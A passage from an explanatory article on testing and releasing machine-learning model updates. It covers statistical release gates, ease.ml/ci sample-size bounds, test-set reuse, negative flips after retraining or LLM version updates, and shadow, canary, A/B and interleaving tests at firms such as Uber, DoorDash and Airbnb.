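If the company instead requires evidence that each slice is *not* worse, it needs no Bonferroni correction. A candidate that is truly bad for hotels must pass the hotel check, and the other nineteen checks don't make that any easier. But a good candidate must also pass all twenty, and if it has a 90% chance on each, it will do so only 12% of the time. Most teams would do better to require such evidence only for overall recall and one or two critical slices, and to use the other checks as alarms.

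Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine many benchmarks into one verdict. Pooling all the questions works best when a model gets slightly worse at everything, and testing the most suspicious drop works best when it gets worse at only one task. The third, Ronald Fisher's method, combines the tasks' separate probabilities and falls between the other two. They suggest raising an alarm if any of the three methods gives a probability below 5%, which could bring the false alarm rate as high as 15%. This weakens their claim to have detected a drop of only 0.3 points in a compressed version of a larger Llama model. The three methods gave probabilities of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, all above the 1.7% limit that a Bonferroni correction would set.

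### ease.ml/ci: from a rule to a number of labels

Programmers use continuous integration systems to test every change to their code automatically. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes one built for machine learning models. A team specifies its release rule and how sure it wants to be that the rule is applied correctly, and the system calculates how many test cases the team must supply.

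The rule can use three quantities: n, the accuracy of the new model; o, the accuracy of the old one; and d, the share of predictions that differ between them. A team might write:

n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01 and d < 0.1 ± 0.01

This requires the new model to be at least 2 points more accurate and to change fewer than 10% of predictions. The ± 0.01 is the tolerance, the largest error the team will accept in each estimate. The team also sets a reliability, such as 0.9999, and the number of releases the test set must last, such as 32.

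Each condition is true, false or unknown. If the measured gain is 3.5 points, the true gain is between 2.5 and 4.5, so the first condition is true. At 0.5 points it is false. At 2.5 points the true gain could be from 1.5 to 3.5, so the result is unknown. The team chooses in advance how the system handles an unknown result. In "false-positive free" mode it rejects the model, which suits a requirement to improve. In "false-negative free" mode it accepts the model, which suits a minimum meant only to catch obvious disasters.

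To calculate the number of cases, the system first uses Hoeffding's bound, which holds however the model's errors are distributed. To estimate one accuracy to within ε, with at most a probability δ of being wrong, the number of cases that suffices is

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With a tolerance of one point (ε = 0.01) and a reliability of 0.9999 (δ = 0.0001), N is about 46,000. To estimate n − o to one point, the system estimates each accuracy to half a point, which multiplies N by four. It also has to divide δ among two accuracies and 32 releases, which adds only 45% because δ is inside the logarithm. The total is ln(640,000)/(2 × 0.005²), or 267,385 cases.

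Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, in which the two models might differ on every example. If the team has already limited changes to 10% of predictions, most cases contribute zero to n − o, as 1,840 of the frauds did. Bennett's bound uses this information. For a share p of changed predictions and H releases, the system needs

N = ln(4H/δ) / (p × h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u)ln(1 + u) − u.

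With p = 0.1 and the same tolerance, this comes to about 29,000 cases. When ε is small compared with p, N is roughly proportional to p/ε², as in the paired formula for the fraud company.

| Cases needed for 32 releases | Developers get no results | Developers learn each result |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's bound | 267,385 | 641,684 |
| Bennett's bound, at most 10% of predictions changed | about 29,000 | about 67,000 |

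Even 29,000 cases is far more than the fraud company used, mostly because the team asked for such high reliability. At 10% disagreement, an ordinary 95% range of ± 1 point for a single release would take about 3,800 cases. Asking for 99.99% reliability across 32 releases raises this to about 22,000 by the usual approximation, and using Bennett's bound to get a strict guarantee raises it to 29,000.

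The team can save more labour by labelling only the cases on which the models disagree. It can find these without labels, and the other cases don't affect the difference in accuracy because both models are right or both are wrong. One release then takes about 21,900 unlabelled cases, of which people label at most 10%, or 2,188. At five seconds per label, that is about three hours' work. But that number of labels is enough to guarantee only one release. For the 0.9999 to cover all 32, the formula gives about 2,900 labels per release if developers aren't told the results and 6,800 if they are.

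Renggli and colleagues tested the system on eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in text, using 5,509 test items. For a tolerance of 2 points, Hoeffding's bound would have required 44,268 items, but the improved method could work with the 5,509 available. Under all three rules they tried, the system finished with the seventh model in use rather than the eighth, which is consistent with the models' test accuracy.

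The system handles only accuracy, which is a problem for the fraud company because its useless model was 99.8% accurate. The system also assumes that the data don't change, and a test set used for 32 weekly releases would be over seven months old by the end. The method is better suited to tasks like sorting customers' emails by topic, where people can label any example within seconds and the topics change slowly.

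### Why each result uses up part of a test set

Suppose the fraud company's developers make 32 variants of the incumbent, each exactly as good as it is, and test them all on the same 2,000 frauds. If the variants' errors vary independently with the standard error of 0.63 points, the highest-scoring variant will appear to beat the incumbent by about 1.3 points. The developers might keep that variant and build on it, although it was only lucky on these frauds. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if no developer sees a test case.

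In ease.ml/ci, a pass or fail gives the developer one bit, and the next model may depend on it. After 32 results there are 2³² possible histories of passes and fails, or about 4 billion, and each could lead to a different model. To guard against all of them, the system replaces the factor of 32 in its calculation with 2³². This factor is again inside the logarithm, so the requirement grows only from 267,385 to 641,684 cases. Under Hoeffding's bound with one-point tolerance, each further result given to developers requires about 13,900 more cases.

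A team can avoid needing these extra test cases by sending the results to someone outside the development team. As a compromise, it can tell developers about failures but replace the test set as soon as a model passes. Until a model passes, every result is a failure, so developers can have seen only one possible sequence of results at each step, and the team needs no more cases than it would without feedback. Once replaced, the old test set becomes validation data, which developers may use freely.

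### How much overfitting happens in practice

Overfitting should be easy to find in public test sets that researchers have reused for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two popular image benchmarks, following the original procedures closely. Models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. The newer and more accurate models tended to lose less, and the ranking barely changed. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the longest history of results to learn from. A gain of one point on the old CIFAR-10 images went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, since they could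 almost recover the old ImageNet scores by choosing only the easiest new images.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data (the public part) during a competition, and Kaggle ranks them at the end on another (the private part). *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each. Most showed little or no overfitting, and even among the best entries the effect was typically under 1 point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets, such as one with 400 public and 100 private examples, or had not divided the data at random.

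These findings are consistent with the mathematics, which covers the worst a developer could do with each test result. Real developers mostly adjust models that already work, and the adjusted models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that this similarity explains the lack of overfitting. If 32 variants get nearly the same frauds right, the luckiest has little advantage over the others. The paper also cites Blum and Hardt, who showed that stronger guarantees are possible when developers react only to models that beat the previous best.

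Release teams have less room for error than competitors do, though. An effect of just under 1 point is small compared with years of progress on ImageNet, but it is larger than the fraud company's 0.5-point margin. The support agent's test set of 200 conversations is also as small as the test sets in some of the Kaggle exceptions. The risk is probably greatest if a program tries thousands of prompts on those conversations and keeps the best, since its choices depend on far more test results than a person's would.

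The fraud company gets a new week of test data every Monday, so reuse poses little risk as long as developers don't keep resubmitting candidates within the week. The support agent's developers could test freely on the 200 conversations and save a second, larger set for versions they want to release. They should replace the second set after using it to decide on several releases, or sooner if scores on it start to rise faster than scores on new conversations.

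## What can get worse when the average score improves?

On the Monday when the fraud company's candidate gained 1.0 point of recall, it caught 90 frauds that the incumbent missed and missed 70 that the incumbent caught. The gain in recall depends only on the difference of 20. But the 70 new misses can still matter, because staff, customers and other software may have come to rely on the incumbent catching them.

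### Counting what breaks

The 70 frauds that only the incumbent caught are negative flips, and researchers call the 90 that only the candidate caught positive flips. For any update,

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate,

where both rates are shares of all the examples. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92% while 3% of all examples flip from right to wrong. Then 5% must have flipped from wrong to right. With 1,000 examples:

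| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Incumbent wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The same two-point gain could come with any negative flip rate from 0% to 8%. At 0%, the candidate fixes 20 errors and breaks nothing. At 8%, it fixes all 100 of the incumbent's errors and makes 80 new ones. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) derive the underlying identity, that the change in accuracy equals the share of cases fixed minus the share broken. They illustrate it with two updates that change the average equally, but one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three in ten.

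A small net change can also result from larger gains and losses that mostly cancel out. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways of teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions about images. One method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but it made 62 right answers wrong and corrected 41 wrong ones.

Papers measure flips in several ways, which give very different figures for the 90% to 92% update:

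| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flips as a share of all examples | 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Negative flips as a share of what the incumbent got right | 30 / 900 | 3.3% |
| Share of the candidate's errors that are new | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| Negative flips compared with the number expected if the models' errors were unrelated | 3% / (90% × 8%) | 41.7% |

Many papers call both of the first two figures the negative flip rate. They are close here because the incumbent is accurate. If it had been right on only 30% of examples, the same 30 flips would be 3% of all examples and 10% of its right answers.

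### Users and software that rely on the old model

Someone who works with a model for long enough learns where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has found that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions for them.

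To test whether such updates do harm, Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to play a game with an AI assistant. The assistant judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. A worker who accepted its answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead get a guaranteed correct answer but earn nothing for that object. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answers would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn which kinds of objects it got wrong, for example blue squares.

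Halfway through the experiment, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got an update that was compatible with what they had learned. For example, an assistant that used to fail on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. These teams earned more than teams whose assistant never changed. Other workers got an assistant that began to fail on objects it used to get right, and their teams did worse than teams with no update. Their results steadied once they had learned the new pattern.

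The researchers designed the game so that players could profit only by knowing the assistant's weaknesses, which means the effect is probably smaller in many real jobs. But the players learned the result of each decision immediately. The fraud company's reviewers would take longer to adjust, because they may wait six weeks to find out that the model has missed something.

Software can also depend on how a model behaves. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a finance department that uses text-recognition software to read receipts and checks the company names against a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle" written with zeros. If an update makes the software read the zeros as letters, the name becomes "Google" and the fake receipt passes.

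In one simulation, researchers trained a character-recognition model on a small clean dataset, then retrained it on a dataset five times larger in which a quarter of the labels for some similar characters were swapped. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit 0 and from 79% to 21% on the capital letter Z, even though nobody had swapped the labels for Z. The researchers estimated that the chance of misreading a fake "Nike" spelled "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%. The original system would already have been a poor fraud check, since they estimated that it misread "G00gle" 85% of the time. But the experiment shows that an update that looks good to the recognition team can damage a component that another team maintains.

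A retrained model can improve on every class of output and still get worse on some kinds of input. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues reversed the labels on many comedy reviews in the training data of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. At some noise levels, the retrained model became more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedies. Comedies made up about 60% of its negative flips (reviews the old model classified correctly and the new one didn't), compared with 20% without the added noise. A team could find this pattern by reading through its negative flips, even if it hadn't thought to measure comedies separately.

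In security, negative flips can also help attackers, who can reuse old malware that a detector no longer recognises. Ghiani and colleagues studied Android malware detectors that learn from new data without retraining on all the earlier data. After some updates, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously caught.

### Retraining alone causes flips

A team can get negative flips without changing its model's data or design. Neural networks start training from random weights, so two training runs may reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of test images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If each copy is right in half of those disagreements, replacing one with the other causes new errors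 on 5.2% of all images without raising accuracy.

Even a large improvement in accuracy can introduce new errors. In one experiment, a far more accurate network replaced AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and the classifications of about 3% of images still changed from right to wrong.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same problem in language tasks. When they retrained BERT, an early language model, with a new random seed, an average of 4.3% of its answers across seven tasks went from right to wrong. Switching to a larger version of BERT raised accuracy at spotting duplicate questions by only 0.35 percentage points, because 2.8% of answers went from right to wrong while about 3.2% went from wrong to right.

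Some of these flips occurred together on similar cases. Xie and colleagues used CheckList, which tests one ability at a time, on models that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The old model made no errors on 500 cases where a synonym replaced an adjective. The larger replacement failed an average of 77% of them across five training runs. Individual models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test, so a few behavioural tests may detect a loss that would affect only a small share of a general sample.

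Simple models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Srivastava and colleagues repeatedly trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on the same credit data. Each retrained copy got wrong an average of 5.5% of the cases its predecessor had got right. The people affected differed from one pair of copies to the next, and about 40% of the test cases flipped in at least one pair. A single customer's negative flip may therefore be weak evidence about the new model, because another training run could have affected different customers.

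### Flips in language models and search

Newer language models are more capable than BERT, but updating them still turns many right answers into wrong ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined six updates to small open-weight models on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 0.6 points. But the new version got 277 questions wrong that the old one had got right, which is 9% of the 3,000 questions and 29% of the old model's right answers.

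The size of the loss depended heavily on the task. On GSM8K, a school maths test, Qwen3 got only 2.6% of the questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On a harder maths test, an updated version of Mistral got 55% of the old version's correct answers wrong, although the overall score rose by 1.8 points. The old version had answered few questions correctly, so these 248 new errors were only about 5% of the 5,000-question set.

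Many of the multiple-choice flips were probably lucky guesses that the next version didn't repeat. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, Qwen2 was right about 30% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, roughly three quarters of its right answers were luck, so it isn't surprising that the next version got 45% of those questions wrong. Most users would not have been relying on those answers.

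When a team replaces the search component that finds documents for a chatbot's language model, some searches that used to succeed can fail, even if more succeed overall. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a standard keyword search method, with three neural search models and tested them on three collections of questions. They counted a search as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top results. With ten results per question, one of the models, E5, raised the number of successes on one collection from 1,600 to 2,959. It fixed 1,422 searches that had failed with BM25 and broke 63 that had succeeded, or 3.9% of BM25's successes. On a smaller set of financial questions, it broke 12.4% of BM25's successes. All three models increased the total number of successes in every setting, but each also broke some searches.

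A broken search often made no difference to the final answer. On one collection, Irankhah and Arif gave the old and new search results to a small language model and compared its answers. Across the three replacements, only 76 of 424 broken searches turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 345 cases, the model had already been wrong with the old results. In the other 79, it had been right, and losing the relevant passage nearly always led to a wrong answer. A stronger language model might have answered more questions correctly from the old results, so more right answers could have been lost.

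### Separating real flips from chance

Some flips happen only by chance, like the 32 or so conversations that the unchanged support agent got wrong on a second run. A team would waste its time searching those transcripts for a cause.

To avoid this, a team can run each case many times on both versions and ask whether the success rate has changed. Sheng and Lu describe work by Cacioli (2026) that adapts the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. A simple version for K runs on each model is

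(p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/K + p₂(1 − p₂)/K),

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates on one case. Suppose the old support agent handles a conversation correctly in 16 of 20 runs. If the new one succeeds in 9 of 20, the index is about −2.5, which is beyond the usual cut-off of −1.96. If it succeeds in 13, the index is only −1.1, and the drop could easily be chance.

Repeating all 200 conversations this way takes 8,000 runs instead of 400, and about five would still appear to get worse by chance even if nothing had changed. Teams can use fewer runs by running every conversation a few times, then repeating only those that appear to get worse and using only the new runs for the final comparison, so that unlucky results from the first round don't count twice.

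When a team trains its own model, randomness in training can change which cases the model gets right. Rerunning the trained model won't measure this, so the team can retrain the production model on its original data with a new seed and count the cases that the original got right but the retrained version gets wrong. If retraining breaks 4% of cases this way and the candidate also breaks 4%, the candidate's new data or design probably isn't the cause.

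### Predicting which answers will flip

If a team could tell which live requests were likely to get worse answers after an update, it could send those requests to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs. One was the candidate's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compared the two versions, for example by measuring how much more probability the candidate gives its answer than the old model does.

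No sign worked best on every task. Confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and was usually sufficient on easier maths. For programming, comparing the two models' probabilities most often added useful information, perhaps because a program can look plausible and still fail its tests. The programming results are uncertain because one of the two test sets had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update. Combining several comparisons rarely did better than the best one alone.

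Flips are also harder to predict in live use than in a test. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model got right, the new model was less confident on a flipped question than on an unflipped one 82–85% of the time. But in live use, nobody knows which questions the old model would get right. With all questions included, the figure fell to 59–63%, where 50% is chance. The new model is also less confident on questions that both models get wrong, and going back to the old model doesn't help with those.

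Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model in three cases. In the best one, this repaired 5 of 17 negative flips on a programming test and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it repaired 31% of the flips but left accuracy unchanged, because the old model wrongly answered other questions that the new one would have got right. In the third, using the comparison signal repaired 27% of the flips but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team would probably do worse on new requests.

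This remedy also requires keeping two models in service, and any signal that compares them requires running both on every request. The remedy is often impossible with a model rented from a supplier, who may not reveal the probabilities or may have retired the old version.

### Reducing flips during training

A team that trains its own model can push the candidate to agree with the incumbent where the incumbent was right. Yan and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the usual training objective. For each training example the penalty is

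[α + β × (1 if the old model is right, otherwise 0)] × (distance between the two models' outputs).

The number α sets how closely the new model should imitate the old one everywhere, and β adds pressure where the old one was right. The researchers call this focal distillation. They tried it and several alternatives on a small image classifier, ResNet-18:

| How they trained the replacement | Error rate | Negative flips (share of all images) |
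|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Giving extra weight to examples the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Imitating the old model equally everywhere (α = 1, β = 0) | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Averaging the outputs of 16 models | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Training the new model to imitate the old one only where the old one was right (α = 0, β = 1) worked poorly. On 5.3% of images, the old model was right and the new one was wrong. Yan and colleagues think the new model has to be trained on the old one's outputs for all examples to learn its behaviour.

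An ensemble averages the predictions of many models, which works because each training run produces different mistakes and these partly cancel out. But the ensemble in the table needs about 16 times as much computing per prediction as a single model. The old model in that comparison was also an ensemble of 16, so a company replacing a single model can't expect the same result.

Xie and colleagues compared voting and imitation on language tasks with a single incumbent. When the new model had the same design, a vote among five models cut flips by 56% and imitation cut them by 31%. When the new model was larger, imitation did better, cutting flips by 36% compared with 21% for the vote. Imitation also slightly raised average accuracy in both cases, so it doesn't always trade accuracy for fewer flips.

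A team can get some of an ensemble's benefit without running many models in production. Xie and colleagues trained 20 models and picked the one that broke the fewest cases when it replaced the others. On one small task it broke 2.8% of examples, compared with 4.3% for a typical model. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models reduced flips as much as averaging their outputs. The result is a single model that takes no more computation to run than one of the originals. The team still has to train all the models, and the models must have the same structure for their weights to be averaged.

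Flips are especially common when a model has to learn new categories. In one experiment in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026), when categories were added to an image classifier, 14.0% of test images from the old categories went from right to wrong. The paper's method makes the new categories artificially easy during training, so the model has to learn the old ones more firmly. It also trains the final model to imitate both the old model and an ordinary retrained model where each is right. This cut flips to 9.3% and left overall error slightly lower, but it requires training two new models instead of one.

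A team can also combine the old and new systems' outputs. Irankhah and Arif merged the rankings from BM25 and each neural search model, still returning ten passages. On one collection, merging cut the broken searches for a model called BGE from 97 to 23, but the net gain fell from 1,177 searches to 873. On another, taking passages from the two rankings in turn cut BGE's broken searches from 143 to 40 and increased the net gain from 604 to 669. Returning all the passages from both rankings would avoid every broken search by this measure, but would give the language model up to twice as much text to process. For models that produce structured outputs, such as the grammatical analysis of a sentence, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) proposes generating several options with the new model and using the old one to help choose among them, which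 also requires running both.

### When to accept flips

A strict limit on negative flips can do more harm than the flips. Replacing one of Yan and colleagues' two identical classifiers with the other would fail a 3% limit, even though accuracy would stay the same. Wrong labels can also make an improvement look like a negative flip, as when a candidate flags a fraudulent case that the company had mislabeled as honest. A cap on changed predictions, like the one in the company's gate, therefore works better as a reason to investigate than as a measure of harm.

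Preventing flips can also remove most of the improvement a team hoped to get from an update. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the new model had a better design and more training data. Trained normally, it had an error rate of 23.8% and broke 3.6% of images. With one version of focal distillation, it broke only 2.3%, but its error rate was 28.6%. Distillation prevented the model from breaking about one image in a hundred, but the model also fixed over five fewer images per hundred.

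Zhang's experiments show how the price changes as the limit gets stricter. A filter decided when the image model should decline to answer, and Zhang set its threshold by how many right answers it could lose on separate calibration data:

| Permitted loss on calibration data | Right answers lost (of 5,626 answerable questions) | Unanswerable questions correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.9% |
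| 0.5% | 8 | 74.1% |
| No limit (default threshold) | 298 | 92.2% |

Without the filter, the model correctly declined 54.6% of the unanswerable questions. Raising the permitted loss from zero to 0.5% added about 610 correct refusals and lost eight right answers, or about 76 refusals gained for each answer lost. Removing the limit added about 915 more correct refusals but lost another 290 right answers, a ratio of only about three to one. Most teams would accept the first change, but whether they would accept the second depends on how much a wrong refusal harms their users.

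The same reasoning applies to any update. When accuracy rises from 90% to 92% with 50 fixes and 30 breaks, the update is worthwhile unless a break does more than 1.67 times as much harm as a fix does good. For the fraud candidate, with 90 fixes and 70 breaks, the limit is only 1.29. If customers are much angrier about a fraud the company used to catch than about one it never caught, the company might reasonably keep the current model.

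The harm may also be temporary. The players in Bansal and colleagues' game learned the assistant's new weaknesses, and a company can speed up this learning by telling its staff what has changed. But software doesn't adjust by itself, so the fake receipts would keep passing until someone rewrote the list. Srivastava and colleagues accept that giving up compatibility for accuracy can be right when the broken cases are rare and the stakes are low.

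A team can set a strict limit on newly broken cases only where they would do serious harm, such as requests to block a lost card, and tolerate more of them elsewhere. Xie and colleagues suggest that users could supply high-stakes examples for the training penalty to protect, but they did not test this.

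## What can live traffic show that stored test data cannot?

Stored test data record what happened under whichever model was live at the time. If a travel site's old ranking model always put a certain hotel on page five, the logs can't show whether guests would have booked it from the top of page one. A stored test also can't show whether the live servers can handle the candidate's load or whether the candidate will annoy customers. To learn these things, a team has to run the candidate on live requests, usually exposing users to it gradually.

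### Shadow tests

In a shadow test, users never see the candidate's outputs, so its mistakes waste only computing time, as long as it can't take real actions. For example, a shadow copy of the card company's support agent must not actually block anyone's card.

*Ship to Production, Darkly* (Nugman, 2022) explains that the delivery company DoorDash starts its fraud models on about 1% of traffic. Engineers look for timeouts, missing data and slow responses, and check that the live code computes the same inputs as the training code. They then shadow all traffic, partly to see whether the extra load slows other systems, because a database query that is harmless at 1% could halt the whole service at full volume.

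Shadow tests usually run for days or weeks, according to Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021). To save computing, Uber's system reuses the inputs it has already fetched for the live model and can limit shadowing to a sample of requests. It can also pause shadow models when the service is under heavy load. A team that often pauses them will have little shadow data from the busiest hours, when a slow model does the most harm.

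If the team can wait for labels, it can also use the logs for a paired comparison of accuracy, because both models scored the same requests. A week of full shadow traffic would give the fraud company about 2,000 fraud cases, compared with about 100 from a 5% canary.

But a shadow test can't show how people react to the candidate. The fraud company could use one to learn how many travellers the candidate would flag, but not how many of them would give up on their purchase. In a chatbot test, the customer's second message responds to the incumbent's answer, so the candidate has to continue from that answer instead of its own.

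### Canary releases and rollback

In a canary release, the candidate model's outputs take effect, so the test can reveal problems in the steps that follow, such as reviewers having too many calls to make. Crashes and delays may appear within minutes, while changes in customers' behaviour can take weeks to measure.

Thousands of engineers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, run experiments on the system that chooses adverts. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025) describes how the company contains the risk. An automatic check of a model's predictions, inputs and computing needs can block an experiment before it reaches live traffic. Meta also uses isolated regions to contain failures, widens each experiment gradually while monitoring its health, and gives engineers a "big red button" for emergencies.

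A canary provides little evidence about which model makes better decisions. The fraud company's candidate B disagreed with the incumbent on 310 out of a million payments. In a two-week canary on 5% of traffic, the two models would disagree on about 31 payments. The company would notice if B crashed, but so few disagreements would hardly show whether B is better.

Breck and colleagues also point out that canaries find faults late. Canaries catch many models that won't load or that produce invalid numbers, but engineers could often have found the cause much earlier with ordinary software tests.

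When a canary goes wrong, the team needs to return traffic to the old model quickly. Breck and colleagues recommend practising rollbacks in normal conditions, so that the team's first attempt isn't in an emergency. The old model also has to remain available. After a warning, Uber's 2021 system retires models unused for longer than a period set by their owners. A team with such a rule should exempt the version it would roll back to.

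A rollback can't recover purchases customers have already abandoned. It also leaves the bad model's effects in the logs, so the team may need to exclude that period from its next training data.

### Uber's release system

In the first half of 2025, Uber added new safety measures to Michelangelo, the platform behind its machine learning models. Michelangelo supports over 400 active uses and makes more than 15 million predictions a second at its peak, so even a small fault can affect many people within minutes. The checks cover a model's whole life:

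| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preparing data | The platform checks for wrong data types and unexpected shifts in values |
| Training | It records statistics on the inputs, the importance of each input and the model's offline performance in a standard report |
| Before release | Teams test the model on past production data, and most critical models also get a shadow test |
| Release | A small share of traffic goes to the new model, with automatic rollback if system measures cross their limits |
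| Afterwards | A monitoring tool called Hue compares live inputs and predictions with earlier ones, and can trigger alerts |

Teams at Uber can choose between two kinds of shadow test. One runs automatically for supported uses and mainly checks for shifts in predictions. The other takes more work to set up but lets a team choose its own measures and share of traffic. Some teams instead run their own experiments on business results, which Uber also counts as shadow tests.

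Uber also gives each family of models a safety score based on the share of live models evaluated in the last 30 days, the share of releases that had a shadow test, unit test coverage, and the share of live models with monitoring and alerts. By mid-2025, over 75% of critical models had reached at least the "Intermediate" level.

The score shows whether the checks exist, so a team could score well with tests that miss important faults. Uber reports that regressions that used to last for days now show up within hours, which is better evidence that the measures work. But Uber doesn't give the number of bad releases before and after the change.

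DoorDash's final step is stricter. After the two shadow stages, an experiment compares the new fraud model with the old one, and the new model takes over all traffic only if it is significantly better. Uber's automatic rollback can miss slightly worse decisions if the system is otherwise healthy. DoorDash's rule should catch them, but rules like it are poorly suited to routine retrains.

### A/B tests

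Random assignment makes the two groups in an A/B test alike on average, so a large enough difference in results must come from the models. Teams usually assign people rather than single requests, so that each person gets consistent service.

The main drawback of a live test is the amount of traffic it needs. Suppose 2% of visitors to a travel site make a booking. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of g in that rate at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7 × 0.02 × 0.98 / g² visitors. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1% takes about 310,000 visitors per group, and detecting a rise to 2.02% takes about 7.7 million.

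*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains why Airbnb's tests take weeks. Guests typically travel only twice a year and may search for days before booking. The ranking is also already good, so each improvement tends to be small.

Before a test starts, the team should decide how long to run it. Lentze (2021), in *Experimentation @Booking.com 2.0*, recommends calculating the required time and rounding it to whole weeks, so the test doesn't include, say, two weekends but only one Monday. Lentze also advises choosing the secondary measures and their expected direction in advance, which prevents anyone from searching the results afterwards for something that improved.

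Checking the results early makes false findings more likely. If a team looks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, it will find one about 19% of the time even when the two versions are identical. It is sensible to stop early only for harm, and only on stronger evidence. With ten planned looks, the team could stop for a drop that would arise by chance at most 0.5% of the time, but wait until the planned end before declaring the candidate better.

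Teams also set guardrail metrics, which must not get much worse while the main metric improves. Response time is a common example. Booking.com once slowed its site by about 30% on purpose and found that its conversion rate, the share of visitors who book, fell by about 0.5%. A candidate with better recommendations could easily reduce conversion by that much if it responded slowly.

A team can test with less traffic by comparing only the users for whom the two models would give different outputs. If the models differ for 15% of users and those users are otherwise typical, this needs about a seventh as much traffic as comparing everyone. But the system has to run both models for each user to find the differences, which can make both versions equally slow. Booking.com adds a control group that uses only the current model so that it can still measure the effect of the delay.

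### Interleaving for rankings

For ranked lists, such as search results, a team can show both models' choices to the same person. Airbnb's method resembles picking sports teams. Suppose the incumbent ranks five homes a, b, c, d, e, while the candidate ranks b, c, a, f, g. A coin toss gives the incumbent the first place in each pair:

1. The incumbent picks a and the candidate picks b. The homes differ, so the list starts a, b, and each model gets credit if a guest books its home.
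2. Both models' next available choice is c. It joins the list without giving either model credit.
3. The incumbent picks d. The candidate would pick a, but that home is already on the list, so it picks f.

The guest sees a, b, c, d, f. If the guest books f, the booking counts for the candidate. People tend to book what they see first, so the coin toss gives each model the same chance of the higher place.

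Interleaving shows each guest results from both models, so differences between guests add much less noise than in an A/B test. Zhang and colleagues at Airbnb needed about a fiftieth as much traffic as an A/B test for the same statistical power. In 29 comparisons, the two methods favoured the same model 82% of the time. Airbnb therefore runs an offline check that takes one or two hours, then uses interleaving to choose candidates for A/B tests.

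Some of the disagreements may be chance errors in the A/B tests, but interleaving also has limits. It can't fairly test a model that chooses homes as a set, such as a mix of prices, because merging two lists breaks up the set. It shows which model's homes guests prefer, but not how many more guests would book if everyone got the candidate. It also has no obvious equivalent for a single decision, such as whether to hold a payment.

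### Do better offline scores bring better results?

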